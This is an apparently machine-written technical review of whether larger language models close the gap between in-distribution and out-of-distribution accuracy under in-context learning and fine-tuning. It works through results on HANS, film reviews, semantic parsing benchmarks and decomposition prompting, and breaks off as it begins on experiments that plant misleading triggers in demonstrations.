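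The RTE columns are more favorable to scale. Between 6.7B and 30B, the ID score stays the same while the HANS score rises by about 10 points. The absolute gap shrinks from 12 points to 1 and the relative gap from 19% to 2%. Effective robustness must also rise by about 10 points, because any baseline predicts the same OOD score for models with the same ID score. So a larger model from the same family, trained on the same data, did better under the shift without doing better on the original task, which is close to what "scale closes the gap" should mean. However, this is a single challenge set, and an ID score of 62% is only nine points above the score for always giving the more common answer.

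The paper doesn't report separate HANS scores for the two labels. Without them, we can't tell whether the 6.7B and 13B models had learned word overlap as a shortcut or had learned nothing and were guessing.

### How firm is the threshold?

The paper doesn't state how many runs of the 13B model generalized with MNLI demonstrations. The wording implies that none did. Suppose so, and suppose that size made no difference between 13B and 30B. Then the four successes could have fallen anywhere among the 20 runs. There are 4,845 ways to choose four runs out of 20, and 210 of them put all four among the 30B model's ten:

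$$p = 2 \times \frac{210}{4845} \approx 0.09$$

The factor of 2 also counts the opposite outcome, in which all four successes belong to the 13B model. This is Fisher's exact test, and its p-value is above the usual cutoff of 0.05. One more successful run would have lowered it to 0.03. If both models saw the same ten sets of demonstrations, as the description of the setup suggests, a test for paired runs is more appropriate and gives 0.125.

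It seems fairly safe to say that the 30B model generalizes more often than the six smaller models as a group. If none of their 60 runs generalized, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.0002, though that is too low if the runs share demonstrations. But ten runs per size are too few to show that the ability first appears between 13B and 30B.

The means also suggest a less abrupt change. With either source of demonstrations, accuracy on HANS was already about 3 points higher at 13B than in the smallest models. At 30B it was 7 points higher with MNLI demonstrations and 11 points higher with RTE demonstrations. A mean of 53% could come from ten runs just above chance, or from eight runs at 50% and two at 65%. In the second case, the comparison would be between 2 of 10 runs at 13B and 4 of 10 at 30B, which is hardly evidence of a difference (p = 0.63).

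However, the count of four and the means may not describe the same prompts. The count comes from a plot for which Mosbach and colleagues selected models by their OOD performance. ICL has no training checkpoints to choose among, so they presumably chose the best prompt pattern. The means all come from the GPT-3 pattern. The choice of pattern matters because only the largest model benefited from the two patterns that spell out the question. More demonstrations did not reliably help.

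### Fine-tuning the same models

The comparison with fine-tuning shows whether the 30B model's success has anything to do with ICL. Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned each OPT model on 16 examples for 40 passes, using the same kind of prompt. During fine-tuning a model's HANS score can swing widely, so a lot depends on which checkpoint one keeps. Worked out in the same way as before, the mean HANS scores are:

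| OPT model | Source of examples | ICL | Fine-tuned, checkpoint chosen on ID data | Fine-tuned, checkpoint chosen on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7B | MNLI | 50 | 51 | 54 |
| 6.7B | MNLI | 51 | 60 | 63 |
| 13B | MNLI | 53 | 61 | 64 |
| 30B | MNLI | 57 | 57 | 67 |
| 2.7B | RTE | 50 | 53 | 61 |
| 6.7B | RTE | 50 | 62 | 66 |
| 13B | RTE | 53 | 64 | 68 |
| 30B | RTE | 60.5 | 59 | 66 |

Fine-tuned models also do well on HANS only above a certain size, but with checkpoints chosen on ID data, that size is between 2.7B and 6.7B. A fine-tuned 6.7B model matches the 30B model with ICL. OPT models therefore become capable of handling these sentences below 30B, which is closer to the size at which 16 demonstrations in a prompt are enough to elicit that capability.

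The paper concludes that fine-tuning beats ICL at 30B on both ID and OOD data, but this depends on how one chooses the checkpoint. If one chooses it on ID data, the two methods are about level on HANS at 30B, and ICL is about 6 points better on MNLI. Fine-tuning wins at 30B only if one chooses the checkpoint on HANS. Users can't do this if they don't know what shift to expect. If they do know, they need very little data to choose the checkpoint. In a test with the 13B model, scores on 50 random OOD examples had a correlation of 0.99 with scores on the full set during training.

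At 6.7B and 13B, fine-tuning beats ICL on HANS either way. The 13B model fine-tuned on RTE scored about 63% ID and 64% OOD, so it had no OOD gap. With more training examples, the larger fine-tuned models improved further on HANS, while the smallest improved only on the ID data. These results don't fit the idea that ICL is inherently more robust than fine-tuning, which earlier work had inferred by comparing large prompted models with small fine-tuned ones.

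The later experiments by Lampinen and Chaudhry favor ICL, but also suggest that its advantage depends on a capable model. The experiments used facts about 110 invented categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words for all the nouns, verbs and adjectives, and questions that required reversing a stated relation or combining two facts. ICL outperformed fine-tuning overall with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, but with the smaller Flash-8B it did worse on some types of question, such as those that combine two facts. This matches the pattern in OPT, where fine-tuning leads at moderate sizes and ICL catches up in the largest model, although two Gemini models are limited evidence of a trend with size.

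Lampinen and Chaudhry also ran a preliminary test with ordinary demonstrations. The model had to learn an invented operation on mathematical expressions, a little like taking a derivative, and apply it to combinations of functions absent from the demonstrations. For both ICL and fine-tuning, performance was very similar on new and familiar combinations. So for some shifts the gap is close to zero to begin with, at least for a model of this kind.

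### A second family

Pythia is a family of open models that saw exactly the same training data in the same order. Mosbach and colleagues repeated the RTE experiment with five of them and report a clear effect of size on both ID and OOD performance. With the GPT-3 pattern, these are the changes in ICL accuracy relative to the smallest model (410M), in points, from the same kind of table:

| Pythia model | RTE | HANS | Gap |
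|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| 2.8B | +7 | +5 | +2 |
| 6.9B | +8 | +1 | +7 |
| 12B | +9 | +5 | +4 |

The ID score rises steadily with model size. On HANS, however, the 2.8B model does as well as the 12B model, and the 6.9B model scores nearly as low as the 410M model. The gap is therefore wider in every larger model than in the 410M one. With the "True or False?" pattern, only ID performance improved with size, so the gap must widen there too. With the minimal pattern, all the models did poorly.

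Up to about 13B, ICL improves faster on the original task than on HANS in both families. OPT has one larger model and Pythia has none, so only one model supports the claim that the gap eventually narrows.

### Film reviews, ANLI and the size of the steps

Under a milder shift, the improvement comes at a smaller size. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, took demonstrations and queries from two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes. They replaced the labels "positive" and "negative" with "Foo" and "Bar", so that a model could not fall back on the meaning of the label words. The models were four versions of InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following variant of GPT-3, in increasing order of size:

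| Demonstrations → queries | text-ada-001 | text-babbage-001 | text-curie-001 | text-davinci-001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → SST-2 | 80 | 91 | 94 | 93 |
| SST-2 → Rotten Tomatoes | 54 | 63 | 90 | 93 |
| Rotten Tomatoes → SST-2 | 44 | 61 | 90 | 92 |

No row uses Rotten Tomatoes for both the demonstrations and the test set, so the scores in the second row could partly reflect harder reviews. The first and third rows share a test set and differ only in their demonstrations. Between these rows, the score drops by 36 points for the smallest model and by 30, 4 and 1 points for the next three sizes. Each score is based on 100 queries and is uncertain by 2 to 5 points, so the 4-point drop could be noise, but the 30-point drop is too large for that.

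Between text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001, ID accuracy rises by 3 points and OOD accuracy by 29. The gap shrinks on every measure, which makes this the strongest result in favor of scale so far. Two things weaken this result. The shift is small, because the sentences in SST-2 also come from Rotten Tomatoes reviews, so it's odd that it hurts the small models so much. The models may also differ in more than size. Lu and colleagues treat the sizes as unpublished and only assume that they increase, although *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* gives 6.7 billion parameters for text-curie-001 and 175 billion for text-davinci-001. text-curie-001 could not do QQP at all, so the size at which ICL holds up under a shift depends on the task.

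Thresholds also occur when demonstrations and queries come from the same distribution. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on ANLI, an inference dataset that people wrote to fool existing models, with demonstrations from ANLI itself. Only the 175B model rose clearly above chance. Lu and colleagues found something similar in PaLM, a Google family whose members differ only in size. On RTE with the labels "Foo" and "Bar", the 8B and 62B models were around chance and the 540B model was well above it. On a hate speech dataset, PaLM had already improved sharply between 8B and 62B. These results make it plausible that hard inference tasks need large models, but they don't measure an OOD gap. A model that has only just learned a task may still lose all of its gain in accuracy when the queries change, as OPT-13B nearly did.

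The steps in size between these models are also very large. GPT-3's two largest models have 13B and 175B parameters, and PaLM's have 62B and 540B. A smooth improvement over a thirteenfold or ninefold increase in size will look like a jump if nobody tests the sizes in between. OPT's last step, from 13B to 30B, is much smaller, so the OPT experiment is a better test of how abrupt the change is.

### Could the metric create the threshold?

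*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls an ability emergent when models perform at random up to a certain scale and well above random beyond it, and describes the suddenness as contested. In the best-known objection, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many such jumps come from the metric. A pass-or-fail score can make smooth improvement look like a jump, and many of the step-like curves became smooth when they replotted them with continuous measures, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts. Schaeffer and colleagues allowed that some jumps could be genuine.

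The effect is easiest to see with long answers. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. If each token is right with probability q, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability q⁵. As q rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. Most of the improvement in the score comes in the second step, although q rises by the same amount in both.

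This form of the argument does not apply to HANS, where the answer is a single Yes or No. But accuracy on a yes-or-no task is still a pass-or-fail score. It records which answer has the higher probability and ignores by how much. Suppose that a model always gets the HANS items right on which word overlap works. On the other half, let its margin (the log-probability of No minus that of Yes) vary between items like a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the average margin rises by equal steps as the models grow, these invented numbers follow:

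| Average margin where the rule fails | Accuracy on those items | Accuracy on HANS as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.1% | 50% |
| −2 | 2% | 51% |
| −1 | 16% | 58% |
| 0 | 50% | 75% |

The last column begins much like OPT's scores with MNLI demonstrations (51, 53 and 57 from 6.7B upwards). Accuracies like these therefore can't rule out an even rise in OPT's margins, but they don't prove one either. Mosbach and colleagues already compare the two probabilities when scoring, so average margins from the same runs would answer the question, but their paper reports only accuracy.

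There is evidence that some thresholds on multiple-choice tests survive a change of metric. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, examined models at intermediate stages of training on MMLU and C-Eval, two collections of exam questions. Besides accuracy they measured the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities:

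$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\left(y_{ij}-\hat{y}_{ij}\right)^2$$

Here N is the number of questions, C the number of choices, ŷ the predicted probability of a choice, and y is 1 for the correct choice and 0 for the others. If the probability of the right answer to a two-choice question rises from 0.45 to 0.55 on every item, accuracy jumps from 0% to 100%, while the Brier score improves only from 0.605 to 0.405. If the metric had caused the thresholds, the Brier score should have smoothed them out. But all three measures began to improve only once the pre-training loss (the error in predicting text) had fallen below a certain value.

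Du and colleagues therefore define emergence by loss rather than size. On that view, a smaller model could cross the threshold with more or better training, and the finding that only the 30B model generalizes would reflect OPT's training as much as its parameter count. But exam questions don't test distribution shift, so the same may not hold for HANS.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also rejects the idea that the abilities disappear under a better metric, citing tasks such as modular arithmetic, where jumps remain. In any case, the metric argument concerns how predictable the improvement is. The out-of-distribution gap is a difference between two accuracies, and OPT-30B answered more HANS items correctly than OPT-13B on average, whether or not the probability of a correct answer had been rising gradually with model size.

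### Qwen, Llama and Gemma

OPT and Pythia are old models by now. Ghosh and colleagues tested ICL in 18 open models of 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, on strings from an artificial grammar. They measured how well a model separates valid strings from invalid ones that differ by a single edit, after up to 32 examples. Within each family, the ranking from best to worst was:

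| Family | Ranking by ICL ability |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 7B, 1.5B, 0.5B |
| Llama-2 | 13B, 7B |
| Llama-3 | 3B, 1B, 8B |
| Gemma-2 | 2B, 9B |
| Mistral | 7B, 12B |
| Pythia | 6.9B, 1B, 2.8B |
| OPT | 1.3B, 6.7B, 2.7B |

Only the Qwen-2.5 and Llama-2 models rank in order of size, and the largest model is best in just three of the seven groups. This seems inconsistent with the paper's remark that size improves ICL in the majority of families. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that the models' familiarity with particular tokens partly explains the results, since changing only the symbols of the language affected ICL more than changing the grammar did. They add that models in one family may have had different pre-training, in which case a ranking within Mistral or Llama-3 does not isolate the effect of size.

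This ranking is for ID strings. To make OOD strings, Ghosh and colleagues changed between one and five rules of the grammar, and they found that models did well only when one rule had changed. They don't break this result down by size. They also ran an MNLI test in which the demonstrations and queries came from different genres of text. ID and OOD performance didn't differ substantially, so larger models had little gap to close. Qwen-2.5-7B did much better than the other models both ID and OOD, which made them suspect that it had seen MNLI during pre-training.

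Repeating the HANS experiment on these families would require larger models, because none of the 18 models exceeds 13 billion parameters. At that size, OPT with ICL scored barely above chance on HANS.

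## New combinations and longer inputs in semantic parsing

Compositional splits in semantic parsing (translating a sentence into a formal language) test whether a model can combine known parts in new ways. In 2022, two groups measured how well larger models do this with in-context learning. Both found that accuracy improved with size and that the relative gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy mostly shrank, but on one dataset a model with 540 billion parameters still lost about 70% of its accuracy out of distribution. The same year, a version of GPT-3 reached at least 95% accuracy on three of these datasets with a different prompting method.

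### Translating commands and questions

SCAN is an artificial dataset of over 20,000 commands, each paired with the actions that carry it out. GeoQuery has questions that people wrote for a geographic database, paired with formal queries. Here is one item from each (m0 stands for a place name):

```
look thrice after jump
JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK

how long is the longest river in the m0
answer(len(longest(intersection(river, loc_2(m0)))))
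```

The GeoQuery output reads from the inside out. It finds what lies in m0, keeps the rivers, picks the longest and returns its length. If a model leaves out `len`, the query returns the river itself, which exact-match scoring counts as wrong. All the results below on these datasets use exact-match scoring.

If the examples and the test questions come from a random split, a model can often find an example with the same output pattern and swap in another name. A compositional split is meant to prevent this. GeoQuery's template split keeps all questions with the same output pattern on the same side of the split, so the model may have seen `len` and `longest` but has to combine them in a pattern the examples don't contain.

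Two other datasets, CFQ and COGS, work similarly. In CFQ, the model translates questions such as "Who directed Elysium" into the database language SPARQL. CFQ's compositional splits keep individual words and symbols about equally common in the training and test sets but make their combinations as different as possible. COGS pairs English sentences with logical formulas, and its generalization set puts familiar words into new grammatical structures.

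Random guessing almost never produces a whole correct query, so the floor on these tests is zero and not 50%.

### Four model families on GeoQuery

Hosseini and colleagues tested ICL in OPT and BLOOM (both up to about 6.5 billion parameters), CodeGen (up to 6 billion), and two sizes of Codex, called Cushman and DaVinci. They crossed the two halves of each dataset to cancel out differences in difficulty. With A(train → test) for the accuracy when demonstrations come from the training half and queries from the test half, the two scores are:

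$$\text{ID} = \frac{A(\text{train}\to\text{train}) + A(\text{test}\to\text{test})}{2}, \qquad \text{OOD} = \frac{A(\text{train}\to\text{test}) + A(\text{test}\to\text{train})}{2}$$

Hosseini and colleagues also chose the demonstrations for each query by repeatedly adding an example with the rarest word or output symbol that the prompt didn't yet contain, until the prompt covered them all. With ten demonstrations, coverage was complete for every model and split, so a model could still fail to combine the parts, but no part was missing from its prompt. However, the procedure requires the correct output, which a real user doesn't know.

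On GeoQuery, larger models had a smaller relative gap in all four families. The models trained on code (Codex and CodeGen) also had higher OOD accuracy, so training on code, rather than size, could explain the differences between families. On CFQ and SCAN, only the two Codex models scored above 1%, so only they can be compared.

The SCAN result shows why a relative gap needs an accuracy next to it. Codex DaVinci averaged 0.16 OOD and Cushman 0.02, and their relative gaps were similar. If g is the relative gap, then OOD = (1 − g) × ID, and the absolute gap is

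$$\text{ID} - \text{OOD} = \frac{g}{1-g}\cdot\text{OOD}$$

When two models have equal g, the one with eight times the OOD score also has eight times the absolute gap. The larger model was much more accurate on new combinations, but it lost the same share of its accuracy as the smaller model and many more percentage points.

More demonstrations didn't have a consistent effect either. Going from one to ten reduced Codex's relative gap on CFQ and GeoQuery but increased it on SCAN.

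### PaLM from 8 to 540 billion parameters

Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022) made the largest same-family comparison in *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, testing ICL in PaLM at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. For each query, a program picked the most relevant demonstrations from the training data. The scores below are for the best program, the target-overlap oracle, which picks examples whose outputs share structure with the correct answer. Scores for CFQ and the template split are averages over three splits each, and the gaps are calculated from the published scores. The last column gives the factor by which the shift reduces the odds of a correct answer.

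| ID test → OOD test | PaLM | ID | OOD | Absolute gap | Relative gap | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFQ, random → compositional | 8B | 35.4 | 4.8 | 30.6 | 86% | 10.8 |
| | 62B | 51.8 | 13.8 | 38.0 | 73% | 6.7 |
| | 540B | 76.5 | 22.4 | 54.1 | 71% | 11.3 |
| COGS, ordinary → new structures | 8B | 61.1 | 35.5 | 25.6 | 42% | 2.9 |
| | 62B | 81.7 | 57.5 | 24.2 | 30% | 3.3 |
| | 540B | 91.0 | 69.0 | 22.0 | 24% | 4.5 |
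| GeoQuery, standard → new templates | 8B | 77.5 | 48.7 | 28.8 | 37% | 3.6 |
| | 62B | 89.6 | 71.2 | 18.4 | 21% | 3.5 |
| | 540B | 92.1 | 77.9 | 14.2 | 15% | 3.3 |
| GeoQuery, standard → longer outputs | 8B | 77.5 | 31.5 | 46.0 | 59% | 7.5 |
| | 62B | 89.6 | 52.4 | 37.2 | 42% | 7.8 |
| | 540B | 92.1 | 63.9 | 28.2 | 31% | 6.6 |

The relative gap shrinks at every step on every dataset, which agrees with the GeoQuery results of Hosseini and colleagues, but the absolute gap on CFQ grows from 31 to 54 points. A large relative gap can also remain after scaling. On CFQ's development data, the 540B model scored 74.6% on the random split and 21.7% on the compositional splits, so it lost 71% of its accuracy there too. On COGS it lost 24%.

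Scale looks less helpful when the gap is measured in odds. If the factor in the last column stays constant as the model grows, effective robustness is zero against a baseline of slope 1. The factor falls slightly on GeoQuery, falls and then rises again on CFQ, and rises on COGS. By this standard, PaLM mostly moved along the baseline as it grew, becoming more accurate on both kinds of query. A slope of 1 is only one possible baseline, but these results don't suggest that the largest model handled the shift unusually well for its ID accuracy.

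In these comparisons, Qiu and colleagues drew ID and OOD queries from different test sets and didn't cross them, so part of a gap may come from a difference in difficulty between the sets. They also ran each split only once.

### Much smaller fine-tuned models

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM at 8 and 62 billion parameters and T5, another Google family, at five sizes from 60 million to 11 billion. They also tried prompt tuning on T5. This method leaves the model's weights alone and trains 100 extra vectors that go in front of the input. These are OOD accuracies only:

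| Model and method | CFQ | COGS | GeoQuery, new templates | GeoQuery, longer outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 60M, fine-tuned | 27.8 | 88.7 | 82.5 | 40.3 |
| T5, 11B, fine-tuned | 36.7 | 89.8 | 82.5 | 38.5 |
| PaLM, 8B, fine-tuned | 34.0 | 90.6 | 86.3 | 43.6 |
| PaLM, 62B, fine-tuned | 53.4 | 93.6 | 85.1 | 44.2 |
| T5, 60M, prompt-tuned | 0.0 | 66.1 | 68.6 | 32.1 |
| T5, 11B, prompt-tuned | 38.1 | 89.5 | 87.7 | 41.5 |
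| PaLM, 540B, ICL, ordinary retrieval | 8.4 | 58.8 | 76.6 | 57.9 |
| PaLM, 540B, ICL, oracle retrieval | 22.4 | 69.0 | 77.9 | 63.9 |

The smallest fine-tuned T5 is 9,000 times smaller than the largest PaLM but does better on three of the four tests, even when PaLM has the oracle. In-context learning does better only on the test of longer outputs.

Fine-tuned models gained little from size outside CFQ. A 180-fold increase in T5's parameters changed its scores on the other three tests by less than two points. The tests left room for improvement. In a sample of GeoQuery items that every model got wrong, Qiu and colleagues attributed only about 15% of the errors on compositional splits to faulty data. On CFQ, PaLM improved a lot with size. Both sizes scored over 99% on the random split, so its gap fell from about 66 to 46 points.

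Prompt tuning scales differently from fine-tuning on the same T5 models. It performs far worse at 60 million parameters but matches or beats fine-tuning on all four tests at 11 billion. So a flat fine-tuning curve doesn't mean that the larger model can't do better, which fits what the OPT experiments on HANS showed about capability and how to elicit it.

The comparison also puts ICL at a disadvantage, because the fine-tuned model learned from all 95,743 CFQ training examples, while PaLM's prompt had room for 1,920 tokens, or roughly 12 to 16 examples. When Qiu and colleagues cut the CFQ training set to 1,000 examples, the fine-tuned models did much worse on both random and compositional splits.

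### Choosing the demonstrations

The ordinary retrieval method in the table is BM25, a search algorithm that ranks examples by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. On COGS, the absolute gap grew with BM25, from 12.7 points at 8B to 18.3 at 540B, but shrank with the oracle, from 25.6 to 22.0. The relative gap was lower at 540B than at 8B with both methods.

A retriever can fail by leaving out something the answer needs. This happened often on SMCalFlow-CS, a set of requests to a calendar assistant. Its cross-domain requests combine creating an event with looking someone up in an organisation chart. For "Schedule a meeting with my manager", the most similar example might be "Schedule a meeting with Alex", but "Who is my manager" is more useful because it shows how to find a manager.

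On the development data, Qiu and colleagues counted how often the query and the demonstrations together contained every symbol in the correct output (coverage), and compared this with the 540B model's accuracy:

| Retrieval method | SMCalFlow-CS coverage | Accuracy | CFQ coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity according to BERT | 7.3 | 1.4 | 65.0 | 7.8 |
| BM25 | 57.7 | 9.5 | 76.9 | 8.0 |
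| Target-overlap oracle | 99.7 | 43.5 | 99.9 | 21.7 |

Much of the apparent failure on SMCalFlow-CS came from incomplete prompts. On CFQ, the model failed on nearly four in five questions even when it had all the symbols it needed, so the difficulty there must lie in how it used them.

This also affects what "out of distribution" means. A program that searches the training data for each query picks demonstrations as close to that query as the split allows. The gap could well be larger for a user who writes one fixed prompt, because its demonstrations aren't chosen to match each query.

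### Which errors change with size

On most splits, larger models produced a smaller share of outputs with unbalanced parentheses, whatever the method. Larger models also avoided some composition errors. For a question about the length of the longest river, for example, the two smallest fine-tuned T5 models left out `len`, while the three larger ones included it.

But larger fine-tuned models were more likely to reuse combinations from their training data. For "which states have cities named m0", the smallest T5 wrote the correct query, while the largest wrote a query for states located in m0. For a meeting "with my team", the smallest T5 looked up the team and invited its members. The largest only titled the event "Team Meeting", which uses only calendar functions from its training data.

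Qiu and colleagues traced some of these errors to how often symbols followed one another in the training outputs. For "what river flows through m0", the 11B T5 model wrote the symbol for "located in" (`loc_2`) instead of the one for "passes through" (`traverse_2`). In the training outputs, `loc_2` followed "river" 51 times and `traverse_2` only 4 times. In 72% of its errors on this split, the model replaced a rarer three-symbol sequence with a more common one. This is a kind of shortcut that nobody deliberately put in the data. Larger size didn't reliably weaken it in fine-tuned models, but it did with ICL.

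Some of the problems specific to in-context learning concern notation more than composition. COGS uses different formats for "a boy", "the boy" and "James". Fine-tuned models learned the distinction, but PaLM got it wrong even when the prompt contained many examples of each, which lowered its accuracy by 29 points. On CFQ, PaLM often added conditions that the question didn't contain.

### Longer inputs

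In SCAN's length split, the training answers have at most 22 actions and the test answers have up to 48. Scoring by exact match would by itself lower the score on longer answers. If each action were right 99% of the time, independently of the others, an answer of 22 actions would be fully right 80% of the time and one of 48 actions 62% of the time.

The split also tests new combinations. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that commands of the form "walk around left thrice" need 24 actions, so none appear in the training set, yet they make up about 80% of the test set.

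*Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used two simpler tasks to separate length from vocabulary. In the parity task, the model decides whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. In variable assignment, it reads a short program that changes true-or-false variables and gives the final value. Both tasks have a step-by-step solution that works at any length.

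Google's LaMDA models were fine-tuned at 244 million, 422 million, 1 billion and 64 billion parameters. For parity, they were trained on strings of 10 to 21 digits and tested on up to 40. For variable assignment, they were trained on 3 to 8 lines and tested on up to 19. All sizes did well at the training lengths and much worse beyond them, and model size made little difference.

In a further parity test, Anil and colleagues fixed every string at 30 digits and trained models on strings with 10 to 20 ones. Accuracy was 100% within that range and, on average, no better than chance outside it. A model that kept a running parity from left to right would also work on strings with 25 ones, so these models were probably counting all the ones at once and mapping each count to an answer, which they had learned only for counts of 10 to 20.

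Training the models to write out the intermediate steps, a technique called a scratchpad, didn't solve the problem either. On longer inputs, the models made mistakes even in early steps that fell within the lengths they had trained on. When Anil and colleagues hid every part of the input and scratchpad that a given step didn't need, the models generalized perfectly on parity. The models had therefore failed at finding the relevant digit among the others.

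Putting the scratchpad in the demonstrations worked better. Anil and colleagues rewrote parity as a story in which people flip a coin or leave it alone, and each demonstration stated which side faced up after each person. Given a few short examples, the 128B LaMDA model could track the coin through 20 people with accuracy well above chance, without fine-tuning. The pre-trained model did much worse on variable assignment.

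Anil and colleagues show that ICL with written-out steps (scratchpad prompting) can extend to longer inputs where fine-tuning fails, but their experiments do not show how large a model has to be. They report results for the method only on the largest LaMDA, plus Codex on variable assignment. The paper's summary lists scratchpad prompting as something that improves with size, but it supports this by citing earlier work on chain-of-thought prompting, which is the same idea under another name.

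### Breaking the problem down

A demonstration can also show how to split a problem into smaller ones. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this in two stages. The first prompt has eight examples of breaking a SCAN command into shorter ones. For "look around right thrice and walk", these are "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk". The second has 14 examples of translating commands. The model translates the short commands in order, and each answer goes into the prompt for the next. On SCAN's length split, the results were:

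| Model | Ordinary demonstrations | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-001 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 60.7 |
| text-davinci-002 (100 commands) | 6.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 |
| code-davinci-002 | 16.7 | 16.2 | 99.7 |

The new prompt raised code-davinci-002's accuracy by 83 points. Zhou and colleagues found the same accuracy on SCAN's other splits and on the full dataset, so the gap had practically disappeared. With ordinary demonstrations, moving from code-davinci-001 to code-davinci-002 raised accuracy by only 16 points. The model still mattered, as the last column shows, but comparing these versions of GPT-3 doesn't isolate the effect of size.

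However, Zhou and colleagues wrote the demonstrations to cover the meaning of every SCAN command, rather than sampling them from the training half of the length split. One command in the prompt, "look around right thrice and walk", takes 25 actions and so belongs in the test half, although the prompt shows only how to divide it, not how to translate it. Good coverage can't explain the whole improvement, because the ordinary prompt used the same 14 commands without the explanations and reached only 16.7%. But the 99.7% doesn't mean that a model worked out the missing pattern from short commands alone. Each subproblem differs only slightly from something already in the prompt, so the method reduces the shift the model faces at each step.

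Least-to-most prompting also depends on a problem that divides easily. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it raised accuracy only from 60.9% to 62.4%, and from 39.1% to 45.2% on problems with at least five steps. Zhou and colleagues report that the model could solve nearly all the remaining problems when a person supplied the right decomposition, so the hard part was dividing the problem. A prompt that teaches a model to divide one kind of problem often fails on another.

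CFQ questions are harder to break into parts than SCAN commands because the translation of a phrase depends on the rest of the sentence. In *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022) had code-davinci-002 parse each question first. A program then used the parse to pick between 4 and 35 demonstrations from a pool of 1,000 training examples, and the model solved a series of increasingly complex questions. It reached 95.0% on CFQ's compositional splits and 99.2% on the COGS generalization set. Since ID accuracy can't exceed 100%, the remaining gap was at most 5 points on CFQ and 0.8 on COGS. Unlike the oracle retrievers, this method didn't use the correct answer to choose demonstrations.

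Set beside PaLM-540B's 22.4%, the CFQ result looks like a triumph of prompting over size, but the prompt accounts for less than half of the difference. On 500 questions from one CFQ split, Drozdov and colleagues compared three methods, with one output per question:

| Method, all with code-davinci-002 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations | 69.8 |
| Chain of thought | 75.4 |
| Least-to-most | 94.4 |

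PaLM-540B with BM25 scored 10.5% on the same split. Without decomposition, the two ordinary prompts are thus 59 points apart, and least-to-most prompting adds 25. The models and output formats also differ. Drozdov and colleagues replaced long database identifiers such as `ns:film.film_art_director.films_art_directed` with readable names such as `art_directed`, dropped some redundant conditions, and ignored differences in order when scoring. A T5 model fine-tuned with the same changes scored within one or two points of earlier results, so the changes don't make the task easier for every model. They may still help a prompted model a lot, because it has to learn the notation from only a few examples.

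Their tests of the separate components support the same conclusion. On 100 questions, choosing demonstrations by the parse gave 55% accuracy, adding brackets to show the structure gave 67%, and solving the parts in sequence gave 83%. Adding a fixed set of basic worked examples raised accuracy to 99%, mainly by stopping the model from wrongly adding or omitting statements of an entity's type. CFQ has conventions about when to include these statements, so some apparent failures to recombine parts are failures to guess the conventions.

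### Recent models and contamination

These size comparisons date from 2022, and all their models are long out of date. More recent work on the same datasets often studies training methods. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and CFQ. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that transformers trained directly on SCAN still fail on longer commands and new templates, while its specialised model, trained on randomly generated grammars, reaches 99.6%. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that many methods are now nearly perfect on SCAN and COGS, but need extra generated data or drastic architectural changes that may not work elsewhere.

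None of this shows how the gap in ICL changes with size in today's models. A current model would probably do well on SCAN and COGS with a good prompt, since code-davinci-002 already did. That would leave little room to measure further progress, and a high score would be hard to interpret because the datasets have been public for years.

The relative gap could shrink because models recombine better or because they have memorized public test items. Crossing the two halves doesn't separate these explanations, because both halves are public. Qiu and colleagues considered it unlikely that the output formats appeared in the pre-training data, but they assumed this rather than testing it.

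Drozdov and colleagues looked for signs of leakage on CFQ. When they asked code-davinci-002 to translate questions into SPARQL without any examples, its queries looked plausible but none was exactly right. They also argue that a model that had memorised the test set would not do so much worse with ordinary demonstrations than with least-to-most prompting, and that the latter makes it translate intermediate questions it can't have seen. The second argument is fairly strong. The score of zero is weaker evidence, because a bare instruction doesn't specify which of many possible notations to use, and a model could retain something of the dataset without reproducing it on request. Anil and colleagues largely avoid the problem by generating their strings and programs at random, so a model can't have memorised the answers to most of the long ones.

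## Experiments that put misleading cues in the demonstrations

The shortcuts in semantic parsing came from patterns that happened to be common in the training data. Researchers can also plant a shortcut in the prompt on purpose, so that they know exactly what a model could pick up and can check whether larger models rely on it more.

A 2023 experiment found that larger models rely more on misleading cues in the demonstrations. A 2026 experiment with correct but misleading demonstrations mostly found the opposite. The two studies test different things, and the 2023 trend is less regular than that paper's summary suggests.

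### A trigger that goes with one label

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, add a trigger (a word, a symbol or a neutral sentence) to the demonstrations with one label. They then add the same trigger to queries that have the other label. A prompt with invented reviews could look like this:

```
Review: Warm, funny and beautifully acted. This is a shortcut. Sentiment: positive
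Review: The plot drags and the jokes fall flat. Sentiment: negative
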